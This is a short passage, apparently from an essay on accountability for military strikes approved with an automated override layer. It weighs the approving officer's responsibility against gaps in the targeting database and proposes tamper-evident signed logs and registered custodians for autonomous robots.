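The officer who approves a strike remains responsible for it, and an officer who sees children in the image can't defend the strike by saying that the layer passed it. But it would be unfair to blame the officer alone for a strike on a clinic that was missing from the database and not visible in the image. A force that blamed only the officer would also have little reason to correct the database.

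Investigators need records that nobody can alter without detection. Englert and colleagues propose a log that anyone can read, in which tamper-resistant hardware signs each entry with a secret key. They also propose registering a legally responsible custodian for every autonomous robot. For an override layer, the signed record should also show who declared the list of rules adequate for the operation.
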